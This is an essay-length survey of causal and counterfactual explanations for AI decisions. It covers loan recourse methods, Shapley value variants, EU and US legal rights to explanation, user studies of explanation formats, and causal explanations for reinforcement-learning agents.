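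A rough causal fact is sometimes enough to guarantee the loan without the true equation. Suppose we know only that a raise never reduces people's savings. Then a raise of 10 is sure to get our applicant the loan, even though we don't know $k$, but it may be more than she needs. The theorem allows for such cases because it is about what can be guaranteed in general.

*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* also questions whether advice is about what would have happened. In its example, a student fails an exam and has to resit it two weeks later, after going to office hours. She wants to know how the second attempt will go. Her ability will be much the same, but her sleep and stress may differ, so even perfect knowledge of how the first attempt would have gone with office hours can't guarantee the second result. However, a university can collect results for many students before and after they take such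 advice, and the paper gives methods for learning from these pairs. Records of people who changed jobs would likewise be good evidence of which of the two models of saving is closer to the truth.

Karimi and colleagues offer two ways to give advice that will probably work. Both assume that we know which features affect which, but not by how much. The first considers a range of equations that fit the data and recommends an action only if the expected result exceeds the decision threshold by a margin, which grows with the uncertainty. The second estimates the action's average effect on people who resemble the person in the features the action doesn't affect, instead of predicting how that person would respond.

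The two methods were tested on simulated loan applicants with seven features. For one type of lending program, advice based on a single set of fitted linear equations worked for only 19% of people, and advice based on a more flexible set worked for 41%. The first method's advice worked for everyone and the second's for 94%, but the recommended changes were about 17% and 54% larger, respectively, than those based on the linear equations. The choice of method mattered less for other lending programs. For one, even the advice based on the linear equations worked 94% of the time.

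In practice we may not even know which features affect which. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, give the example of a mortgage applicant whose bank can't tell from its data whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents people from saving. The easiest advice under each assumption fails under the other. Advice to reach a certain level of both savings and debt is slightly harder to follow, but it works either way, because if the applicant sets both herself, it doesn't matter which affects the other.

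Their algorithm searches for advice that works under every causal graph consistent with the data. In a simulation with 20 features and 1,000 refused applicants, it found such advice for 341 people, and the advice worked for 251 of them. When they relaxed the requirement so that advice could fail under some of the graphs, more people got advice (436), but it worked for fewer of them (184). Even under the strict requirement, about a quarter of the advice failed, presumably because the equations for each graph were still estimates.

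Other recent work still takes the causal model as given. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) studies how people's responses to advice change both their features and the outcome the lender is trying to predict, and leaves uncertainty about the causal graph to future work. The field has become better at working with partial causal knowledge, but all of these methods still need some.

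### Saying what to leave alone

Correct advice can still mislead. Suppose half of any raise goes into savings, so that a raise of 5 is enough. The bank tells the applicant that she would have been approved with an income of 55. She gets the raise but spends all of it, so her score is now 55 + 2 × 30 = 115, and the bank refuses her again.

Beckers distinguishes three readings of such a sentence. In the XAI literature, it usually means that all other features stay at their actual values, which makes it false, because she would need an income of 60. In the literature on causation, it usually means that other features change as they normally would, which makes it true. The third reading holds some features fixed and lets the rest change. He thinks an explanation meant to guide action should specify which features it holds fixed and which ones people must not interfere with. The bank should tell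 the applicant that an income of 55 would have been enough, provided she kept saving as usual. Her savings would stay at 30 only if she spent the part of her raise that she would normally save.

Approved loan applicants may need explanations too. In one of Beckers's examples, a bank tells an applicant that her income and her initial deposit are enough for a loan. She concludes that she doesn't need such large savings, spends 20,000 and loses the loan. Another applicant earns 250,000, which is enough whatever her savings are. If the bank tells her this, she knows she can spend her savings. An input counterfactual wouldn't help her much. Her savings are also enough by themselves, so no change to her income alone would have led to a refusal.

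Beckers proves that the three readings agree whenever no input affects another, which helps explain why researchers who treat inputs as independent can overlook the difference. His definitions assume perfect knowledge of the causal model, which he admits is hard to get, but his practical suggestion doesn't require it. For example, an adviser with only a rough idea of how people save can still warn an applicant not to spend the raise.

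### Dividing the credit among features

Many explanation tools give every feature a score instead of picking out one or two. The best-known scores are *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. In XAI, the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the program's output for this case and its average output. These scores therefore address why the program gave this output rather than its average one, though people rarely state that foil.

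To calculate the scores, we add the features one at a time and note how much the expected output changes as each one joins. A feature's score is its average contribution over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $S$ runs over the groups of features that don't include $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected output given only the features in $S$. Researchers disagree on what to assume about the features outside $S$.

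*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the example of a program that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, but outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and they are 0 or 1 with equal chance. For the case (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the difference to be divided between the two inputs' scores is 0.5.

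One option is to *condition* on the features we know, by asking what output to expect in cases with those values. If we learn that $x_2$ is 1, we can infer that $x_1$ is 1 too, so we expect an output of 1. The other option is to *intervene*, by setting $x_2$ to 1 at the program's input and drawing $x_1$ from its usual distribution, which gives an expected output of 0.5.

| Known features | Expected output when conditioning | Expected output when intervening |
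|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditioning, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.25. With intervention, $x_1$ adds 0.5 in either order and $x_2$ never adds anything, so the scores are 0.5 and 0.

Janzing and colleagues argue that only the second answer describes what the program did. They separate a person's real features from the values typed into the program. Anyone can type in an unusual combination, so the only causal knowledge needed is that the inputs cause the output. The second answer comes from doing what the clerk did many times and averaging the results. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who popularised Shapley values in machine learning with their SHAP software in 2017, had defined the scores by conditioning and used the second method as a shortcut. If Janzing and colleagues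 are right, that definition was wrong and the shortcut gives the correct scores.

For a formula that adds up its inputs, the intervening version is easy to work out. Suppose the average applicant at our bank has an income of 60 and savings of 30, so the average score is 120. Our applicant's income gets 50 − 60 = −10 and her savings get 2 × (30 − 30) = 0. Income accounts for the whole gap between her score and the average. Her savings get zero because they are average, even though savings of 35 would also have got her the loan.

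The main objection to intervening is that it tests the program on cases that never occur, such as $x_1=0$ with $x_2=1$. A program may behave oddly when given the record of a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, but that behavior may not matter to anyone. Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland objected on these grounds, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts, and preferred conditioning for risk management. But conditioning requires a statistical model of how the features are related. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both approaches.

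They also differ on whether a feature that the program ignores should get credit. If a hiring program receives applicants' race but uses only their postcode, conditioning still gives race a score because race predicts the postcode. An auditor may well want to know that race predicts the output, but it would be wrong to tell an applicant that the program used her race.

### Shapley values with a model of the world

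Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, also use interventions, but imagined ones in the world rather than at the program's input. Their example is a program that predicts bike rentals. Let $x_1$ mean that a day is warm and $x_2$ that it is summer, and suppose the program uses only warmth. Making it summer would make the day warm, so the expected output given summer is 1, and each feature gets 0.25. Summer's share is entirely an indirect effect, through warmth.

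Now suppose that $x_1$ is summer, $x_2$ is warmth and the program looks only at the season. Warming a day doesn't turn it into summer, so the method of Heskes and colleagues gives 0 to warmth and 0.5 to summer. Conditioning gives 0.25 to each feature in both cases, and intervening at the input gives 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$ in both. Only the scores of Heskes and colleagues depend on what causes what in the world.

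One argument is that people tend to explain things by comparing them with what is normal in the circumstances. Suppose it is 13 degrees on one day in autumn and one in winter. If the program uses only temperature, changing its input gives the same explanation for both days. But people tend to compare each day with what is normal for the season, and 13 degrees is cool for autumn and mild for winter.

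Even a correct model of the world doesn't determine the scores. Another version, by Christopher Frye and colleagues, counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Summer then gets the full 0.5 and warmth gets nothing, even though the program uses only warmth. Heskes and colleagues think the better choice may depend on the context. Depending on the method, the credit for one prediction can go entirely to warmth, go entirely to summer, or be split equally between them.

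Intervening at the input seems clearly the best way to find out whether a program works as intended, because a mistaken belief about the weather can't distort the result. The versions that use a model of the world suit someone running a bike shop who wants to know why demand is high. But their scores combine facts about the program with facts about the world, so a surprising score could come from either.

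The dispute continued in 2026. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used tool, intervene at the input by default, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditioning as the standard approach. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the two as answers to different questions. Intervening addresses what happens when someone forces a feature to a different value, and conditioning addresses what we should expect after observing the feature's value. *Null importance* (2026) points out that the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on how we define $v$. Separating the two questions seems the right way to end the dispute, but it makes a chart of Shapley values hard to interpret unless its makers say which version they used.

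*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows how easily people can misread such a chart. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In the paper's simplified model, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. A reading of 125 is therefore typical of both a diabetic who has eaten nothing and a healthy person who has eaten 100 grams. For the same reading, a good program lowers its estimate of diabetes if the patient has had a big breakfast. Conditional Shapley values therefore give carbohydrates a negative score, and a reader might conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

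Martin and Haufe propose a version that uses the causal graph and gives carbohydrates a score of zero. They conclude that feature scores need causal knowledge about the world. That is right if we want to learn about diabetes, but the negative score correctly described the program, because entering a bigger breakfast lowers its estimate. A score of zero would hide that the program uses breakfast at all.

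### What the law accepts

In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wrote that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. They proposed input counterfactuals partly as explanations companies could give people without being legally required to. The law has since moved towards input counterfactuals.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her too low. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An expert for the Austrian court thought she should get the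 formula, her own data, the value the agency had assigned to each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so she could check the result.

The Court decided the case, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says people are entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge an automated decision. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used. If the company thinks this would reveal a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh the competing interests.

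The Court held that handing over a complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. But it said the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is very close to an input counterfactual. The judgment doesn't require companies to use this form or to predict what would happen if the woman changed something about her life.

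Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk AI system, such as one for credit scoring, to make a decision that significantly affects someone. The person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, which is vaguer than what the Court said about different data. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this article applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal didn't change the date for Article 86, but the right is hard to use before the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

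For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons when they turn someone down. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to send an adverse-action notice that either gives the specific main reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that this applies even when they use an algorithm too complex to understand. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. But the lender doesn't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant, and can just list "length of residence". Our applicant might learn that the problem was her income without learning that another 10 would have been enough.

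The official commentary on Regulation B suggests two ways for lenders with a scoring system to find the main reasons for denying credit. They can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Both methods are contrastive. For a system that simply adds up points, the second amounts to ranking factors by their Shapley values, computed by intervening on the inputs.

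The commentary also says that reasons based on a scoring system may relate only to factors that the system scored. A lender that relied on conditional Shapley values could easily break this rule. In the example from Janzing and colleagues, each feature would get −0.25 for the case (0, 0), so the notice would list both $x_1$ and $x_2$ as reasons for the low output, even though the program ignored $x_2$.

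## Experiments on how people use causal and contrastive explanations

Laws on automated decisions assume that people can use the explanations they get, but researchers have seldom tested this. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 21% included any tests with users.

Existing experiments measure different things. In some, people report whether they like an explanation or trust the system. Others test whether people can predict what the system will do next, or whether they make better decisions themselves. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

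### "Because" and "if"

An app that tells you that you are under the legal alcohol limit for driving could give a causal explanation, "because you drank on a full stomach", or a counterfactual one, "if you had drunk on an empty stomach, you would have been over the limit". The two contain much the same information, but *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reviews evidence that people process them differently. People who hear a causal explanation at first picture only what happened, while those who hear a counterfactual also picture the alternative. In an eye-tracking experiment, people who heard a counterfactual looked at images of both, while people who heard a causal sentence looked only at images of the facts. Picturing two possibilities takes more effort, which may be why people who reflect on a bad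 event come up with twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual ones.

People's own causal knowledge also affects what they conclude. Byrne found in 1989 that most people who hear that a lightning storm means a forest fire, and that there was a storm, conclude that there was a fire. Far fewer do so if they have also heard about dry leaves, because they realise the leaves might have been wet. Similarly, someone who hears that a driver was over the limit because he drank six units may not expect the same verdict for the next driver who drank six, since that driver may have eaten more.

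### Predicting a breathalyser app

Warren and colleagues had 127 people learn to predict whether a simulated app, SafeLimit, would judge someone to be over the alcohol limit. The app used a standard formula to estimate blood alcohol from five inputs: units drunk, drinking time, weight, gender, and whether the person had a full stomach. Participants guessed the verdict for 40 people and saw the right answer after each guess. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 5. Another group read that he was over the limit because he drank 5 units, and a control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted 40 new verdicts without feedback or explanations.

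Over both rounds, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Guessing would have scored about 50%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant. The groups differed more in how much they liked the explanations. On a satisfaction scale that goes up to 40, the counterfactual group averaged 27.8 and the causal group 22.8. On a similar scale for trust, the averages were 26.2 and 20.2. The control group's average fell between the other two on both scales.

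People preferred counterfactual explanations to causal ones, but counterfactuals didn't make them reliably better at predicting the app's output. Even the small difference in accuracy may be due to the explanations' content rather than their form. People learned from the counterfactual that John would have been under the limit with 3 units, while the causal sentence only repeated a number already on the screen. "He was over the limit because he drank 5 units rather than 3" would be causal and just as informative, but the experiment didn't include explanations like that.

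Participants got better at judging the effects of gender and a full stomach from the first round to the second, whichever explanations they saw. They didn't get better with weight, units or drinking time. This makes sense because 5 units may be too many for one person and fine for another, so a counterfactual about John's drinks doesn't help much in judging anyone else's. Baron expected that people who understand a decision could draw conclusions about similar cases, but eight explanations for each input weren't enough for that here.

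Other experiments also found that explanations can affect satisfaction and accuracy differently. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes one by van der Waa and colleagues, in which counterfactual explanations raised satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions. In one by Wang and Yin, people predicted the system better but did not reliably feel more confident or trust it more.

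People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood things like zips and helicopters. People gave themselves high ratings, but lowered them after trying to write a step-by-step explanation of how each one works. Satisfied users of an AI system may likewise never have tested their understanding of it.

### The same formula with unfamiliar labels

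Celar and Byrne kept the information in their causal and counterfactual explanations more nearly equal. The counterfactual explanation, which gave no new numbers, was only that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units. The matching causal explanation was that she was under the limit because she drank few units.

In their first experiment, 177 people rated 16 explanations and then predicted 16 new verdicts. Some used SafeLimit, and the rest used ChemSafe, a made-up app that decides whether a chemical is safe to handle. ChemSafe used the same cases and logic but with unfamiliar labels, such as pH instead of units of alcohol and "PNEC rating" instead of stomach fullness. People rated the counterfactuals as more helpful for both apps, but predicted equally well with either kind of explanation. Familiarity had a much larger effect, as people were right 66% of the time about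 alcohol and 56% about chemicals.

In the second experiment, 173 people decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical, and the researchers counted a decision as accurate if it agreed with the app. This time the counterfactual group was more accurate overall, but its advantage was limited to cases where it was safe to go ahead. In the unsafe cases, people were more accurate after causal explanations. Celar and Byrne suggest that explicitly mentioning the bad outcome, such as being over the limit, helps people decide. The counterfactual mentions being over the limit when someone is under it, and the causal explanation does so when someone is over it. If they are right, the advantage doesn't come from contrast itself.

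Two more experiments, with 184 and 186 people, used apps that reversed the usual rules. SafeLimit now claimed, for instance, that someone was over the limit because she drank few units. After seeing 16 such verdicts, each with an explanation, people still expected the app to follow ordinary facts about alcohol. They matched its verdicts only 42% of the time when predicting them and 43% when making their own decisions, both below chance. For chemicals, where they had no reason to expect different verdicts, the figures were 52% and 53%. People also no longer rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations.

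### Did anyone vary the causal model?

The comparison between alcohol and chemicals comes closest to testing whether the listener needs a causal model. The cases and the form of the explanations were the same, but people already have a rough idea of how alcohol affects the body and no idea what a PNEC rating does. That rough idea raised their scores by about ten percentage points when it matched the app and lowered them by about ten when it didn't. However, every group got explanations, so we can't tell whether people used their knowledge to understand the explanations or relied on it and ignored the explanations.

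None of these experiments varied the explainer's causal model. The first two by Celar and Byrne changed only the wording and the labels. The last two reversed both the causal claims and the verdicts, so the explanations still described the app correctly. To test whether explanations need a causal model, researchers would have to keep the app fixed and compare explanations based on a correct causal model with explanations based on a wrong one, or on correlations alone. A study with the computer game StarCraft II came closer, but it was about an agent's policy rather than single decisions.

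### Finding the right foil

Most of these explanations compare the system's output with the nearest alternative, which may not be the one the listener had in mind. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the listener's alternative in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*.

The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. A simulated AI recommends pilates for her, but many people would choose resistance training. The contrastive explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. It leaves out Natalie's fitness and her liking for indoor group activities, whereas an ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates.

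To find what to mention, the researchers used a simple scoring formula. For each consideration $k$, such as flexibility, they calculated

$$\Delta_k = w_k\,g_k(\text{person},\text{fact}) - w_k\,g_k(\text{person},\text{foil})$$

Here $g_k$ measures how well an exercise suits the person on consideration $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that consideration, estimated from an expert's choices. The explanation mentions only considerations where $\Delta_k$ isn't zero. A second set of weights, estimated from laypeople's choices, predicts the exercise most people would wrongly pick, which becomes the foil. GPT-4 then turns the result into sentences.

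Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with help, then another five alone. The table shows how often they followed the AI when it was wrong, and their scores on the last five questions, adjusted for their scores on the first five.

| Group | Later score without help | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
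| Contrast with a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% | 59% |

People who saw the predicted foil learned significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations. This is good evidence that contrastive explanations can improve people's own decisions, at least within one session, but the reason is less clear. A random foil did only slightly better than an ordinary explanation, which suggests that the choice of foil matters, but the difference between predicted and random foils was only marginally significant. Using the participant's own choice as the foil did not work best, although it should have if a good foil is what matters. This may be partly because participants who agreed with the AI got an ordinary explanation instead.

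While people had the AI's help, explanations that used the predicted foil didn't make them more accurate than ordinary explanations did (56% and 58%). The foil also didn't protect them from bad advice. Whenever the AI was wrong, the foil was also wrong and a less common choice, so the explanation compared two wrong options and supported one of them. On those questions, people with AI support chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it.

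How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they learned. Those whose own choice served as the foil felt less competent and less free than those who saw a predicted foil, but they learned about as much. People don't seem to enjoy having an AI wait for their answer and then explain why it is wrong.

To produce these explanations, the researchers needed the AI's scoring formula, which is a simple model of the system, and a statistical model of what people tend to choose. They did not write a causal model of exercise and health. GPT-4 supplied causal facts about the world, such as that cardio helps people lose weight, and participants could learn from these facts without anyone writing equations for them.

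### Selecting what people find relevant

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, tested selection in a similar way. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI whose explanations highlighted the words that most influenced its prediction. To make the explanations selective, the researchers first asked people which words they found relevant in a small set of reviews. They used the answers to predict which words people would find relevant in new reviews, and gave those words priority in the explanations.

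The 118 people in the first experiment provided this input themselves. In the second, with 161 people, a panel of similar users provided it. There was evidence that selective explanations improved people's decisions and made them less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. People also felt they understood the AI better. Giving their own input made the AI seem more useful but added to their workload, and Lai and colleagues think some benefits came from giving input rather than from the selection itself.

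This kind of selection needs a list of what influenced the program and some knowledge of the listener, but again no model of the world. It can also hide the program's flaws. Suppose the program rates a review as positive mainly because it names a popular actor. Most people would call the name irrelevant, so the selective explanation would play it down and highlight words like "moving" instead. The reader might then judge the review more accurately and feel that she understood the program, without noticing that it relied on the actor's name. Better decisions about reviews therefore don't prove that people understand the program better.

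### Colliding balls

All these experiments give people an explanation, but Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, studied how people judge causes for themselves. Participants watched clips in which ball A hits ball B, and B goes through a gate or misses it. One group rated how far A caused B to go through, and another rated whether B would have missed if A hadn't been there. Across 18 clips, the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.96, according to Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*.

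To check whether both groups were just reacting to how the collisions looked, the researchers made pairs of clips in which the balls moved in exactly the same way. In one clip, B would have gone through the gate if A hadn't hit it. In the other, something would have blocked B anyway. People said that A prevented B from going through in the first clip but not in the second. In a separate eye-tracking experiment, people who had to judge whether A was a cause often looked along the path that B would have taken without A. People who only had to say where B ended up did this much less.

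The researchers propose that people run a rough simulation in their heads. They start from what happened, remove ball A, and imagine where B would have gone. This is close to abduction, action and prediction, except that people are unsure of the result. The researchers model this uncertainty by adding random errors and running the simulation many times. If B misses the gate in three out of four runs, the model gives 75% certainty that A caused B to go through.

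People also care about how an outcome happened. In one clip, A hits B, which knocks a third ball, E, through the gate. People thought E would have gone through even without B, but they still gave B a fair amount of responsibility. In another clip, B knocks away a ball that was about to stop E. People thought E would have missed without B, but they gave B little responsibility. Maya's fraud flag is like B in the first of these clips, because the bank would have refused her without it too. So people would probably call the flag a cause, and it is one under Halpern's definition.

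These results support the information claim as a description of what people look for. They give the model claim less support, because participants relied on a rough feel for how balls move, which few could have written down as equations. An applicant has no such feel for how a bank's program works, so someone has to tell her what it would have done if her income had been different.

### Are variables and equations enough?

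Karimi discusses an objection to his own position that draws on this research. The objection is that people think about the physical world in terms of objects, forces and properties such as mass and friction, which a list of variables and equations may be too simple to capture. For example, the equation "the bottle shatters if Billy's rock or Suzy's rock hits it" leaves out the speed and angle of each rock, so we can't use it to work out how the bottle would have shattered if one rock had come in a little lower. Gerstenberg and colleagues therefore represented people's knowledge as a probabilistic program, a computer program with some random steps. Their program creates a table and some balls, then simulates how they move. We can remove a ball or shift it slightly and run the program again.

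One reply is that we can build causal models at higher levels of description. In the model of the gas grill, the variable "flame" replaces a vast number of burning molecules. This is legitimate as long as turning down the flame in the model has the same effect on the meat as the corresponding change to the molecules. Researchers in *causal abstraction* study when such replacements are possible. In a neural network, they might group thousands of numbers into one variable that means "low income". Karimi considers this promising but says it remains an open research area.

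The reply is convincing when the variables are too small to mean anything to people, as pixels are, but less convincing about objects. We can include a variable for whether ball A is present only if we thought of ball A when we built the model, but people can easily imagine a ball that nobody has mentioned. Similarly, an applicant might ask whether a letter from her employer would have helped, when the bank's form has no place for one.

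Still, the objection is about what form a causal model should take. Causal models let us intervene and compute what would have happened, and we can do both with a probabilistic program. Gerstenberg himself describes such programs as representing people's causal models. If he is right about how people think, Karimi should stop insisting on equations but can keep most of his argument.

### When a counterfactual sounds like advice

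People often use counterfactuals about their own past to plan what to do next. Celar and Byrne give the example of someone who thinks "I would have got high marks if I had studied more" and decides to study more. Similarly, a loan applicant who hears that she would have been approved with an income of 60 may well plan to raise her income, although her savings might fall when it rises.

This is a risk, but these experiments did not show it, because their participants predicted verdicts or made decisions about fixed sets of facts and never tried to change the facts and ask the app again. Warren and colleagues note that understanding a decision may be only a first step towards recourse, and that counterfactual explanations should focus on features that correspond to real actions.

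Their own app shows why. According to one of its explanations, Mary would have been under the limit if she had weighed 80 kg instead of 75. This describes the app correctly and could help someone predict its next verdict. But if Mary put on 5 kg of fat, the same drinks would still raise her blood alcohol almost as much as before, because alcohol spreads through the water in the body and fat contains little water.

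## Explaining agents that learned their behaviour

The SafeLimit app gives one verdict about a fixed set of facts. The bank's agent, which chooses when to offer customers loans, makes a series of decisions, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Many such agents learn by *reinforcement learning*. At each step, the agent observes the *state* of its surroundings, chooses an action, arrives in a new state and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent's policy to raise the total reward, without anyone telling the agent which action was right. In *model-free* reinforcement learning, the agent becomes more likely to do what has led to high rewards, but it never builds an explicit model of how its actions change the state.

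Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and notes that counterfactual explanations are still rare in the field. They are harder to produce for a learned agent than for a loan refusal. Someone who asks "Why didn't you do B?" may want to know what state would have led the agent to choose B, which is a question about its policy. But often they want to know what would have gone wrong after B. Answering that requires working out which state B would have led to, what the agent would have done there, and so on, perhaps to the end of the game. There is no record of these events because they never happened, and the policy alone can't predict them because it gives the agent's action in each state but not the state that follows.

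### Chains from actions to rewards

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, answer such questions with an *action influence model*, a causal model in which each arrow also carries the name of an action. Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base, train soldiers called marines and attack an enemy. The agent has four actions and nine state variables. The method works as follows:

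1. Someone draws the causal graph by hand. Building a supply depot increases the number of depots, for example, and training marines turns depots and barracks into a larger army. Attacking with that army destroys enemy units and buildings, which earns the reward.
2. While the agent learns to play, the method stores each state, action, reward and next state. From these records it fits an equation for each variable and each action that affects it. A step in which the agent built a depot updates only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.
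3. To explain an action, the method follows the arrows from that action to the reward. If the chain is long, it keeps the first and last links and drops the middle.
4. To explain why the agent didn't do something else, the method builds a second chain for that action, uses the equations to work out the values along it, and keeps only what differs between the two. This is Lipton's Difference Condition again.

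Suppose the agent has one supply depot, two barracks and 22 units. It builds another depot, and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. According to the model, barracks would have been the better choice if the agent had had three depots and everything else had been the same. The explanation therefore contrasts one depot with three. A template puts this into words, saying roughly that building a supply depot is more desirable, in order to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

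That sentence leaves out the most useful part of the calculation, which is that three depots would have been enough to make barracks the better choice. The stated goal is no reason to prefer depots, since barracks also help to destroy the enemy. The same sentence could also answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", so a listener who wanted a contrast might not notice that she had been given one.

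Madumal and co-authors accept that having to supply the graph is a weakness, but they think it is tolerable. Saying which variables affect which is much easier than writing the equations, and people can test the arrows against data. The equations also need to be accurate enough only for explanation, a lower standard than an agent would need for planning its moves.

### Predicting the agent's next move

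Madumal and colleagues first tested whether the equations could predict what six different agents would do next. For each equation, their program compared a variable's predicted next value with its current value, and guessed that the agent would take the action with the biggest difference. This assumes that the agent does whatever changes the situation most, which they admit is only an approximation. With linear equations, the guesses were right about 95% of the time for StarCraft II but only 57% of the time for BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot. The method can't accurately handle continuous actions like the robot's, such as how hard to push with each joint.

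They then ran a study with 120 people, split evenly into four groups. Each person watched five short clips of the StarCraft agent and could ask "why" or "why not" about its actions. Two groups got causal explanations and saw the relevant part of the graph, and one of these saw a more detailed graph, with actions broken down into smaller steps. A third group got "relevant variable" explanations, such as that an action is likely to increase a certain variable, and the fourth got no explanations. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action, scoring two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer.

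| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little. Counting only correct answers, the causal group was right 68% of the time and the group without explanations 53%. The causal group did significantly better than people who got no explanations (p = 0.006) and people who got relevant variables (p = 0.034), though the paper's text swaps these two values. People who got detailed causal explanations didn't do significantly better than either of those groups.

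People also rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones, but the ratings for understanding were not significantly higher. There was no significant effect on trust. Madumal and co-authors suggest that people may need more interaction with an agent before they trust it, or that their agent may not be a trustworthy StarCraft player.

### What the four groups had in common

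This study is more relevant to the need for causal models than the experiments with SafeLimit, because two groups got explanations from a causal graph and a third got explanations from another source. But the two kinds of explanation differed in several ways. The causal ones mentioned the agent's goal, gave a chain of effects, could contrast one action with another, and came with a picture of that chain. The relevant-variable ones named a single effect of the action, with a simpler picture. Any of these differences could have produced the higher scores. For example, it may have been enough to tell people that the agent was trying to destroy buildings.

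Length is a less likely reason, since the detailed explanations contained more information and did no better than the shorter ones. But that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the graph either, because both groups had one.

The relevant-variable explanations were also causal, since "This action is likely to increase the number of depots" describes what an action does. The explanations from the causal graph just gave people more causal information. That is some evidence that people can use information about a chain of effects, but it isn't evidence that the explainer needs a graph to find that information, because an experienced player could have written the same sentences.

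To isolate the effect of the graph, the researchers could have given another group explanations with the same template, length and goal, but based on a graph with some arrows reversed. To test the effect of the contrast, they could have shown another group the correct chain for the chosen action without any comparison.

### A good move and the agent's reason for it

A more serious problem is that an action influence model describes the game, and the agent may not choose its actions on that basis. A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges that the equations model "the environment rather than the policy". The equations can show that building a depot was a good idea, but not that the agent built one for that reason.

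Suppose the bank's agent waits six months before offering a customer a loan, and a model of the environment correctly predicts that an immediate offer would have pushed her too far into debt. The agent may still have learned to wait whenever a customer opened her account less than a year ago, and may ignore debts altogether. In that case, avoiding debt would be a sensible reason to wait, but it wouldn't explain why the agent waited. We could test whether her debts affect the agent's decision by changing them in her file and seeing whether it still waits. Like the clerk's intervention, this changes the agent's input and doesn't require a model of how loans affect customers.

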